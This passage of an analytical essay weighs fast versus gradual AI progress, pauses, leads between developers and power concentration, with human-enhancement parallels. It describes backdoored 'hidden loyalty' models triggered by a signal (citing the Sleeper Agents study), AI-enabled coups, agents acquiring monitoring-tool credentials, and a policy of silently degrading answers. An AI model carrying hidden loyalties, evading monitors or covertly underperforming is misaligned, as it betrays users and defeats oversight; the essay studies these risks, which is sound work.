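| METR publishes its review of the research risks from Anthropic's July models | 16 weeks |
| Most measures in the SAFE AI Act start | 18 months |

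At its recent pace, Google would release about 45 more models in 18 months, but that number overstates the problem because most releases are small steps. How long a remedy lasts is a more useful measure. Routine monitoring could have caught every case in METR's early record, but within months agents had credentials for a monitoring tool. Gains look gradual enough for OpenAI's engineers to act before the next large step, since they had new controls in place within weeks, but too rapid for Congress to do the same.

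An early warning is less useful if experts cannot tell that they have received it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thought the models might already have passed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. It published this view in November, four days before Claude Fable 5.2 came out.

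Laws can also miss the systems that cause trouble. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins only when a model goes on the market, and the main model in the breach never did. By 10 August, three weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, American lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). But no major bill on frontier AI had become law by early December.

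A rule written in advance can work much faster than a new law. OpenAI's internal safety policy had already committed it to pausing development if a model reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability. When the company decided in August that a model called Astra might have reached that level, it did not have to debate its response from scratch.

### Whether people can still stop

A patient can stop taking a drug, and a regulator can withdraw it. Clinics could stop editing embryos, but they could not undo the edits in people already born. For heritable changes, keeping the first edited generation small may therefore matter more than improving the method slowly.

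A company can stop training an AI system by shutting down the run, and OpenAI showed in 2026 that a leading developer will sometimes do this. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one stage of training for its latest models. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold. Its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, which is substantial but manageable for the company. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. By mid-October, its flagship model was Astra.

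A longer pause would be harder, because competitors might carry on. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but weakened that promise in February 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) notes that the company's progress has also sped up, although its chief executive has called for a slowdown. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, thinks the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so it could not pause alone for long without losing the lead. Also, nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights.

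Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared OpenAI's 2023 promises to those of an oil company that vows to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The 2026 pause is some evidence against this suspicion, because OpenAI delayed an important product. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) found no assurance that companies under market pressure would give themselves enough time.

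Gradual gains might make a joint stop more likely. According to the summary *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord thinks many people doubt that the United States and China could agree not to build superintelligence because the dangers still seem abstract. If progress is gradual, people can see what existing systems can do instead of having to extrapolate. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI also supports an organisation that could coordinate a slowdown.

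### Lives lost by waiting

Slower progress also has drawbacks. Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and advanced AI might prevent many of those deaths. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence works, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, and the average rises to 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it today gives people an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 whenever x is below 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the assumed benefit. It would fall to 33% if a successful launch gave people an average of only 60 years left.

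Bostrom's next model allows people to wait while safety research lowers the risk. The best waiting time is:

(1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens today, and r is the rate at which research reduces that chance. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ and m₁, about 2.5% and 0.07%. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends an immediate launch. The formula gives these waiting times:

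| Chance of catastrophe today | Research cuts it by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting often causes more deaths than it prevents when research makes little progress, and a short wait is enough when research is very fast. The formula can also favor launching even at high risk. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the recommended time to launch is as soon as the chance of killing everyone falls to 19%.

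In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best strategy is often to develop AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Researchers would learn fastest during the pause because they could study the actual system. This strategy is compatible with taking small steps at the end, when the danger is greatest.

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the support for faster development in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* abhorrent in present circumstances. An obvious objection is that the paper's calculation counts only people alive today. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom agreed that this was not his overall moral view and said he wanted to examine one part of the problem at a time. Another reply is that gradual progress would still bring medical advances. Bostrom doubts that these would lower death rates quickly, since new treatments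 need long trials before they reach many people.

The same conflict exists in human enhancement. In 2003 Bostrom called for "careful, incremental exploration" of what humans could become, partly because people cannot know in advance which parts of themselves they would be willing to give up. But in the same essay he argued for developing the technology as quickly as possible, citing the 150,000 people then dying each day.

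### Longer exposure to other dangers

Slow progress also leaves humanity exposed for longer to engineered pandemics, nuclear war and the misuse of existing AI, all of which a more advanced system might help prevent. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed this exposure against the danger from AI and was surprised how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few per cent.

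How long to delay superintelligence depends on how quickly research reduces its risk and how large other dangers are, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose superintelligence has a 20% chance of ending humanity if it arrives today, research cuts that risk by a tenth each year, and a successful launch would remove all other dangers. If those other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, waiting the first year would lower the AI risk by about 2 percentage points and add only about 0.1 points of other risk. Waiting remains worthwhile until the AI risk falls to about 1%, which takes almost 30 years. If the other dangers are ten times as large, the best wait is about eight years.

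Bostrom's formula gives eight months for the same starting risk and rate of research. Most of the difference arises because his formula maximises the years that people alive today can expect to live, while this calculation maximises the chance that humanity survives. Longer exposure to other dangers justifies speed only if those dangers are large or safety research is making little progress.

### Computing power that builds up

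Bostrom also warns that a pause could lead to a sudden jump later. If a government bans large training runs but factories keep making chips, unused computing power accumulates, which is known as a hardware overhang or compute overhang. Researchers may also find better algorithms during the ban. When it ends, developers can use the accumulated computing power and any better algorithms all at once.

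Suppose the computing power available for a training run and the efficiency of algorithms both double every year. After a three-year ban, a developer could immediately train a model with 64 times as much effective computing power as the last one. Without the ban, people would first have seen models with 4 and 16 times as much.

The size of the jump depends on how the pause works. A two-week pause under the same assumptions would add only about 5%. In a long pause, companies might buy fewer chips because they could not use them for training, or governments might limit chip production. Governments could also lift the ban in stages, raising the limit on training each year. The overhang is therefore a serious objection to a long ban that ends suddenly, but a weaker one to slow and steady progress.

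### Losing influence without a sudden event

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose control of their future even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of the work, they need people less. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated and employed. People who earn less may also have less political influence to protect what they still have.

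Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that even if every AI system did what its owner wanted, firms that gave AI more authority would often do better than firms that kept people in charge, and competition would force the rest to follow.

All of this could happen gradually. If wages start at 60% of national income and lose one percentage point a year, they fall to 20% after 40 years, and no single year looks like a crisis. Small steps might even make the loss easier to accept.

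But rapid gains would put people under the same pressures with less time to resist. If the change is slow, people can use their votes, savings and bargaining power while these are still effective, perhaps to give everyone a share in the ownership of AI. They could not rely on visible failures as a warning, because each decision to use more AI may benefit the person who makes it. They would need to track something like the share of income that goes to wages, and agree on a response before that share had fallen far.

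## When speed concentrates power

A six-month lead in AI gives a small advantage if progress is slow and a large one if it is fast. If capability doubles every D months and rivals follow the same path L months behind the leader, the leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable as they are.

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times | 8 times |
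| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times | 4,096 times |

The effect is stronger if progress accelerates. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 3, and so on. When the leader completes its second doubling, it is twice as capable as a rival six months behind. When it completes its tenth, less than six months later, it is about 256 times as capable as that rival.

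This arithmetic is the main reason to expect rapid gains to concentrate capability, but it assumes that rivals stay the same number of months behind however fast everyone moves. They might instead stay the same amount of progress behind. If they are always half a doubling behind, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable at any speed, and its lead in time shrinks from six months to about two weeks as the doubling time falls from a year to a month.

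Which assumption is more realistic depends on how rivals catch up. If they do the same research themselves, with AI that is also getting faster, the lead in months should shrink. But if they have to wait for the leader to sell a product, for an engineer to change jobs or for builders to finish a data centre, the wait may be no shorter than before, and the leader makes more progress during it.

Even a large ratio between rivals' capabilities may not give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate all others. A company whose AI can complete tasks 64 times as long as its rivals' AI can is not necessarily 64 times as powerful.

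### One project against the world

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a late 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky about whether a single project could outgrow everyone else. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that each help improve the others. It keeps its main improvements to itself and uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive. Eventually its costs are so low that it can enter most industries and dominate them.

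Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. Tools have often improved one another, but these bursts of progress usually end quickly. By Hanson's count, no more than three in history had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart led a skilled team for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team did not come close to displacing anyone, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should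 do any better.

Yudkowsky thought the important difference was recursivity, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Engelbart's tools helped engineers but didn't change their brains. An AI system that does AI research can improve the researcher itself. Yudkowsky's precedent was the human brain, which allowed one species to take over. Hanson replied that he saw no greater cumulative advantage for AI systems than for human teams with good tools.

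Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of what determines how far a winner gets ahead. Leads tend to be larger when competitors start with unequal resources, when winning once makes it easier to win again, and when success depends on a few crucial choices. They tend to be smaller when information leaks, when competitors share technical standards, and when companies need one another's products. Hanson noted that the form of life now found on Earth seems to have eliminated every other form, while farming and industry spread more evenly. He thought the main reason was that information had come to leak much more easily. Yudkowsky added that many actors can use the same good design, but an AI that seizes computing power can keep others from using that power.

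Evidence from 2026 gives each of them some support. AI is speeding up AI research at least somewhat, as Yudkowsky's argument requires, but ideas still spread quickly between companies, and no company has left the rest far behind.

### A decisive lead in a slow takeoff

Many people who expect a slow takeoff think it would prevent any one project from dominating, because progress would be spread across many companies and countries, and if one got ahead, the others could combine against it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's picture of an Industrial Revolution 10 to 100 times faster than the first, but still thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, would be able to take over the world if it chose to.

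Kokotajlo's argument starts from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships soon made those steamships obsolete too. He borrowed the Elo rating from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have had at least that advantage over the entire world of 30 years earlier. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, the world would make 30 years' worth of it in four months to three years, so a lead of that length might be enough to give one country the same advantage over the rest of the world.

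The comparison with the past is weaker than it looks, because a country's military strength depends partly on the world around it. Germany in 1939 depended on foreign suppliers and transport links that did not exist in 1910, so its army, if sent back to 1910, might soon have run short of fuel and parts.

One project could get far ahead without inventing more than everyone else combined. In Kokotajlo's simple model, each project publishes some innovations and keeps others secret. It can use its own secrets and everything public. Suppose the leader makes 12 innovations a year and nine rivals make 10 each. The rivals publish half of theirs and the leader publishes nothing. After ten years, the leader can use 570 innovations, and each rival can use 500. The leader produced only about 12% of the total, but it is ahead because it used its rivals' published research and kept its own secret.

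With these numbers, the leader has only 14% more innovations than a rival. The gap would widen if more innovations helped a project make new ones faster, as they would in an intelligence explosion.

Kokotajlo thought a project could keep its secrets for long enough because spying and leaks depend on people and would not become 10 to 100 times faster. The Soviet Union had spies in the American atomic bomb project and still needed four more years to test its own bomb. The leading project could also rely on investors' money, so it would not have to sell products that others could copy. Kokotajlo thought a whole economy was much harder to keep secret than one AI project. Britain tried to stop the machinery of the Industrial Revolution from spreading abroad, but entrepreneurs and spies smuggled out the plans.

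In the essay's final scenario, the leading project is six months ahead, which Kokotajlo equates to 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, and the lead would reach the 30-year mark only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

Kokotajlo found a more serious problem a few months later. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. The model shows that the leader's stock of extra ideas can grow, but not that the lead stays the same number of months as everyone speeds up.

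In the example above, the leader is 70 innovations ahead and each rival gains access to 50 more every year, so the lead is 1.4 years. If everyone now works ten times as fast, a rival needs only about seven weeks to get 70 more. Those seven weeks still equal only 1.4 years at the old pace, far short of the mistaken figure of 30.

Part of the argument still holds if leaks take a fixed amount of time. Suppose every secret gets out after one year. A leader that works ten times as fast then has ten times as many unleaked secrets at any moment, and its rivals may not be able to reproduce them all before they leak. The danger is greatest when the leader's research speeds up a lot, its rivals' research speeds up less, and information spreads as slowly as before.

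Rivals might also form a coalition and stop sharing their ideas with the leader. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than a trade embargo, since AI research depends on a few talented people talking to each other. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a single project with a decisive advantage. But a coalition of many countries would have many members to satisfy and would probably be harder for one person to control than a company.

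### Leads in 2026

Researchers usually measure a lead by taking a model's score and finding when a developer that is ahead first reached it. They most often compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which the public can use only through the owner's service. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that combines many tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public tests with results on private ones. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked only at hacking skill.

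| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model behind best closed model, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model behind best closed model, same date | 177 days | Raschka |
| Open-weight behind closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed models, public tests | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
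| Open-weight behind closed models, private tests | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open-weight behind closed models, hacking | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Chinese behind American models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind American models, April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's model looked about two months behind on the tests the company reported, but eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that are not public. Developers can train a model on public tests, deliberately or not, so the larger figure is probably a better guide to how the model handles unfamiliar work.

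An eight-month lead made a considerable difference in capability. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds were about 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance of solving, OpenAI's would succeed about 93% of the time.

The gap narrowed in the autumn, at least on public indexes. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the Chinese model had scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind the closed model that had first reached its score on Raschka's index. That lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out. By the same measure, the best Chinese model is only about three months behind the best American one.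 But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading closed models on hacking tasks in July. A small gap on a general index can therefore hide a larger one in a dangerous skill.

The long-term trend is less clear. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the gap was widest in December 2024, at almost 10 months, when DeepSeek released V3, and has since shrunk to between 2 and 3.5 months. One strong release can shorten the measured lag by months, so the trend depends on the starting date.

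Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, gives real figures for the lead-time formula in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The report uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models complete successfully 50% of the time. For closed models, that length has doubled about every 5.5 months, and open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind. The best closed models can therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. For open-weight models, the length has doubled every 3.9 months. They would catch up in about 11 months if both trends continued, but either trend could change before then.

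These records also allow a rough test of whether leads, measured in months, shrink as progress speeds up. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. If leads had shrunk in proportion, lags would have roughly halved, but there is no clear sign that they did. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the average open-weight lag was three months, and its figure for 2026 is four. On Raschka's index, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, close to the 64 days for Moonshot's model in November 2026. The formula's assumption of a fixed lag holds up reasonably well so far, but a twofold change of pace is a weak test of what would happen at ten times the speed.

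Comparisons of published models also leave out the systems companies use only internally. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview within the company on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April. If companies typically use their systems internally for six weeks before launch, a company's best system is about four and a half months ahead of the best open-weight model. That lead would make it about 1.8 times as capable if capability doubles every 5.5 months, and more than 20 times as capable if capability doubles every month. The lead over other large AI companies is probably smaller, since they have internal systems too.

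### Chips and copying

A rival with an exact copy of the leader's model would still need chips to run it. The AI Futures Project estimates, with little confidence, that China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. With that share, China could run about one copy of a model for every seven in the rest of the world. If AI systems do the research, running more copies also speeds up progress, so the side with more chips can gain a lead in software too.

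Chips are also much harder to copy than ideas, because a competitor can learn a training method from a paper in an afternoon but needs years to build a chip factory. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. This concentration could help a government that controls the supply extend its lead. It also means no AI company is self-sufficient, which was one of Hanson's reasons to expect the gains to spread.

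Abilities can also leak through distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a leading model's answers, without needing the weights. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. People disagree about how much such copying has helped Chinese developers, because they also do original research and publish some of it.

A model trained mainly on another model's answers might do well on familiar questions and worse on new kinds of work. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results at CAISI fit that pattern, but they would also fit a model trained on questions like those in the public tests, so they don't settle the dispute.

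Distillation limits a lead only when the leader lets outsiders use its model, because they need the model's answers to train their copy. It also takes time to collect the data and run the training. Suppose a copy is ready two months after the original goes on sale. The copy would be only slightly behind if capability doubled every year, but the leader would be four times as capable as the copy if capability doubled every month.

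Theft would close the gap faster, because stolen weights work as soon as the thief has enough chips to run them. The AI Futures Project doubts that Anthropic and OpenAI are secure even against current AI agents, although the weights may be better protected than the rest of the companies' systems. Weak security makes it harder for one company to dominate, but it could also let someone worse obtain a powerful system.

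### From a lead to power

Rulers have always needed other people to cooperate. In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials tried to take power in Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI could make such refusals matter less. If machines can do the work of soldiers, police and civil servants, a leader no longer has to persuade people to go along.

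A plot is also harder to keep secret when more people are involved. Suppose each person who knows about a plan has a 1% chance of exposing it. A plan that needs 1,000 people has almost no chance of staying secret, while one that needs 100 has a 37% chance and one that needs ten has a 90% chance. The real chances would depend on who the people were and how well they knew each other, but a plotter who can replace most of them with AI is less likely to be exposed.

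*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identified three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems openly loyal to that person. Someone could build hidden loyalties into AI systems that appear to serve everyone. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems very good at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

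Hidden loyalties are the hardest of these to foresee. An AI company's chief executive, or an employee with enough access, could train a model to behave normally until it received a certain signal and then act for that person. If the army, the police and the courts all used the model, it might be able to help with a coup from inside all three at once. It might also pass the loyalty on to later models if it helped to train them. Broad access would offer no protection in this case, because hundreds of millions of people could be using a system that ultimately served one of them.

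Researchers have shown that part of this is technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The trigger was simple and the models were far weaker than today's, so the experiment does not show that a model could recognise the right moment for a coup and hide its loyalty until then. But it gives a company's customers good reason not to rely on ordinary tests to find a hidden loyalty.

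A group outside government could also turn a lead into power. In Hanson's UberTool story, a company gains power by underselling its competitors. In Kokotajlo's, power comes from weapons a generation ahead of everyone else's. Both routes would take longer than the AI research itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. New weapons also need factories and trials. A project might therefore be far ahead in software long before it could defeat an army, and rivals with nuclear weapons could still threaten to retaliate.

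The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years and did not try to take over the world, though it had few bombs for much of that time. Whether anyone uses a decisive strategic advantage depends on who has it. Kokotajlo thought a project with a trustworthy AI might use its lead to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised ones, but he was more worried that the leading project's AI would not be trustworthy.

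Speed would also leave less time for anyone to object. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if history had run ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that the American side would have chosen a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours. Courts, parliaments and foreign allies need days or months to oppose a seizure of power, so a group that gains a large lead within weeks may be able to act before they have agreed on what is happening.

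The argument that rapid gains concentrate power is therefore strongest when the leader keeps its best system secret, has a large share of the chips and can use AI in place of other people. Without these conditions, rapid gains might leave several strong companies competing, as they do now.

### Leads in human enhancement

The lead-time formula hardly applies to human enhancement, because known methods do not make anyone's abilities double repeatedly. A clinic that selects embryos might add a few IQ points per generation. Its competitors can learn the method from published research, so the country that uses it first has little to keep secret. A government that tried to hide such a programme would have to do so for the 20 years its first children took to grow up, which is longer than Britain managed to keep its machinery secret.

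The slow pace of biology protects an early lead in one respect. A country that adopted the same method ten years later could not make its children grow up faster, so its first enhanced adults would also arrive ten years later. But with gains of a few points, a ten-year lead would be unlikely to give anyone the power to dominate.

How much of the advantage passes to later generations depends on who has children with whom. Suppose selection raises the genetic part of a group's IQ by 3.5 points. If its members have children with people outside the group and do not select again, the children keep about half the gain on average, and the grandchildren about a quarter. If they have children only within the group, their descendants keep nearly all of it. If they also select again in each generation, the gain could reach about 14 points after four generations, or roughly a century.

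Money could strengthen the effect, because if enhanced people earn more, they can more easily pay for better methods for their own children. This is a form of the cumulative advantage on Hanson's list. An elite could become entrenched this way even though no single step was large. But other people would have decades to notice the gap and vote for wider access. They would not have that time if a company gained a decisive lead in AI within a year.

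Iterated embryo selection could shorten that century to less than 25 years, and brain emulation would remove even that delay. The owner of the first working emulation could put many copies to work while competitors were still trying to scan a brain.

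## The argument for broad access

If one company or government could use a lead in AI to dominate everyone else, an obvious remedy is to give more people the same abilities. Many supporters of broad access have other reasons, such as fairness or cheaper products, and they mean different things by "access".

### Five kinds of access

People can have access to a capability by using it, modifying it, building it, sharing the income from it, or having a say in how others use it.

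| Kind of access | Example in AI | Example in human enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Using | Sending questions to a chat service | Taking a drug that improves memory |
| Modifying | Retraining a model whose weights are public | Changing the software in one's own brain implant |
| Building | Training a new model | Manufacturing the drug |
| Sharing the income | Receiving a dividend from a tax on AI companies | Owning shares in the drug's maker |
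| Having a say | Electing a government that sets rules for AI | Voting on whether clinics may select embryos for intelligence |

A society can have one of these kinds of access without the others. Hundreds of millions of people use AI systems they cannot alter. A start-up can modify an open-weight model even if it can't afford to build one. Alaska pays most of its residents a yearly dividend from a fund that began with oil revenue, although few of them could produce oil themselves. Voters in a democracy with nuclear weapons have some say over those weapons, but no private citizen may own one.

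In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski gives an example of people who can use an AI system but have no say in its policies. Anthropic adopted a policy that could make its product's answers worse, without telling the user, if the user seemed to be training a competing AI system. The company reversed course after researchers criticised the policy. Konwinski objected mainly to the company's assumption that the decision was its own to make.

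The kind of access people need depends on the problem it is meant to solve. A free chat service does not replace lost wages, and a dividend would not stop a company's owners from seizing power.

### Bostrom's wide-access condition

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom set three conditions for exploring what humans could become: global security, technological progress and wide access. Ideally, everyone could choose whether to become "posthuman", a being with vastly greater capacities than people have now. Bostrom distrusted collective plans for improving humans, partly because of the history of eugenics.

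The essay gives eight reasons for wide access. Wide access would reduce inequality, be fairer, show solidarity and respect for other people, and relieve suffering on a larger scale. It would also help win support for the transhumanist project and make any given supporter, and the people that supporter cares about, more likely to benefit. Finally, it might lead people to explore a wider range of ways to live. Most of these reasons concern fairness or welfare. None concerns preventing a catastrophe, so they would apply equally if enhancement were perfectly safe.

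Bostrom also insisted that the people already alive should get the opportunity. He argued that painlessly killing the whole population and replacing it with six billion similar people would be wrong because human beings are not disposable. For a similar reason, creating a new posthuman population would not make up for leaving the existing one behind.

Bostrom took wide access as a reason to develop the technology quickly, other things being equal, because anyone who dies before it arrives never gets access. But the number of people who miss out also depends on how fast the technology spreads. At the death rate Bostrom cited, about 1.1 billion people die without a life-extending treatment if it arrives in 20 years and reaches everyone immediately. If it arrives in ten years but reaches only 1% of people for the next 20, the number is about 1.6 billion.

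Bostrom put limits on both speed and access. He thought careful, incremental exploration might be indispensable. He also called global security the most fundamental requirement and wanted strong action against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, so his support for wide access to enhancement did not extend to every capability. The essay has no rule for a capability that could serve both enhancement and mass destruction, such as an AI system that can design medicines and dangerous viruses.

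### Domination and exclusion

In *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation* (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan, the legal scholar Tony Cole and the political scientist Robert Keohane argued that when a powerful innovation spreads slowly and only some people can get it, those people may be able to dominate or exclude the rest.

People can be dominated without being poor. For example, a new communications technology might give its owners far more influence over national politics than other citizens have. Buchanan and his co-authors hold that this would be unjust even if everyone else remained comfortable.

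Their example of exclusion involves "enhanced cooperators". Suppose several biomedical enhancements together make people much better at thinking, communicating and coordinating, and these people develop a more complex and very productive way of working together. If most people have the enhancements, anyone without them may be unable to take part in the most important work, or may do it badly. The unenhanced have lost none of their abilities, but they are in effect newly disabled. American law treats reasonable accommodation for people with disabilities, such as ramps into courthouses, as a right rather than charity. The three authors thought exclusion from the new economy would be a matter of rights too.

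Innovation can also reduce injustice. Cheap calculators help people who are bad at arithmetic, and phone cameras make it easier to hold the police to account. Some drugs that improve thinking appear to help less able people the most.

Buchanan and his co-authors considered three strategies for making innovation more just:

- **Prohibition** stops people from developing or spreading an innovation that would increase injustice. The authors had little faith in it, because nobody can reliably predict an innovation's effects and research tends to move to countries with looser rules.
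- **Creation** encourages useful inventions that the market neglects. The US Orphan Drug Act, for example, gives grants and longer exclusive rights to companies that develop drugs for rare diseases.
- **Diffusion** spreads existing inventions faster. Examples include vaccination programmes, subsidised computers and the teaching of literacy, which the authors counted as a cognitive enhancement.

They concentrated on diffusion and proposed a Global Institute for Justice in Innovation, which countries would set up by treaty. Its main power would deal with high prices under patents. A patent lets its owner keep competitors out, so a pill that costs $1 to make might sell for $20. The institute could authorise a country to license other firms to make the pill, in these steps:

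1. The institute puts the product on a watchlist and privately notifies its producer.
2. If the product still spreads too slowly, the institute issues a public warning.
3. If that fails too, the institute announces a proposal for compulsory licensing and invites comments for perhaps 45 or 60 days.
4. An assembly votes. One possible version has eight members each from industrialised countries, developing countries, charities and innovative firms. Immediate action needs a supermajority overall and a majority in three of the four groups.
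5. The producer gets another chance to change its policy before a country uses the authorisation.

A licence would cover only certain countries and last from one to ten years. The institute would pay the patent owner a fair price, between nothing and the full monopoly profit. It would pay directly rather than through a royalty on each sale, which would raise the price for patients. The paper predicted that the institute would rarely use its power, since the threat of a licence would usually persuade producers to lower their prices.

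The plan has obvious political difficulties. In a review of Buchanan's book *Beyond Humanity?*, the philosopher Jonny Anomaly called the plan "quixotic" because the burden would fall mostly on a few firms in a few powerful countries (Anomaly, 2012). Funding is also a problem. Buchanan and his co-authors rejected a rival plan, an international fund to reward drug companies for reducing disease, partly because rich countries had broken earlier promises of aid. Those countries had pledged 0.7% of national income in 1970, but 37 years later only five small European countries exceeded that target. The institute would need less money than the fund, but it would still depend on governments for it.

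The plan also suits drugs better than AI. A generic manufacturer can often work out how to copy a pill, but another company could not copy a leading AI model without its weights, which the owner keeps secret. It would also need many chips to serve the public. The proposal allows extra payments when a manufacturer needs secret information, but an AI company might refuse to sell its most valuable asset at any price a public institute could afford.

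Faster progress makes slow diffusion more harmful. Anomaly pointed out that the rich could gain a large advantage from new enhancements before the old ones became cheap. Suppose patents keep each new enhancement out of poor people's reach for 15 years, and each one adds 3 points to a person's score on a test. If a new one appears every five years, the rich stay 9 points ahead. If one appears every year, they stay 45 points ahead. Poor people eventually get every enhancement in both cases, but the gap does not close while progress continues at the same pace.

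### When everyone has the advantage

Branford (2021), in *Enhancing Human Lives*, argues that even if the institute worked perfectly and everyone received the same enhancement at once, people's lives might not get better. He imagines putting each person in a separate box and asking what would improve that person's life. Many choose a drug that sharpens thinking, hoping for a promotion or a shorter working week. But when everyone has received the drug and left their boxes, their rivals for promotion have improved just as much, and employers may expect more work for the same pay.

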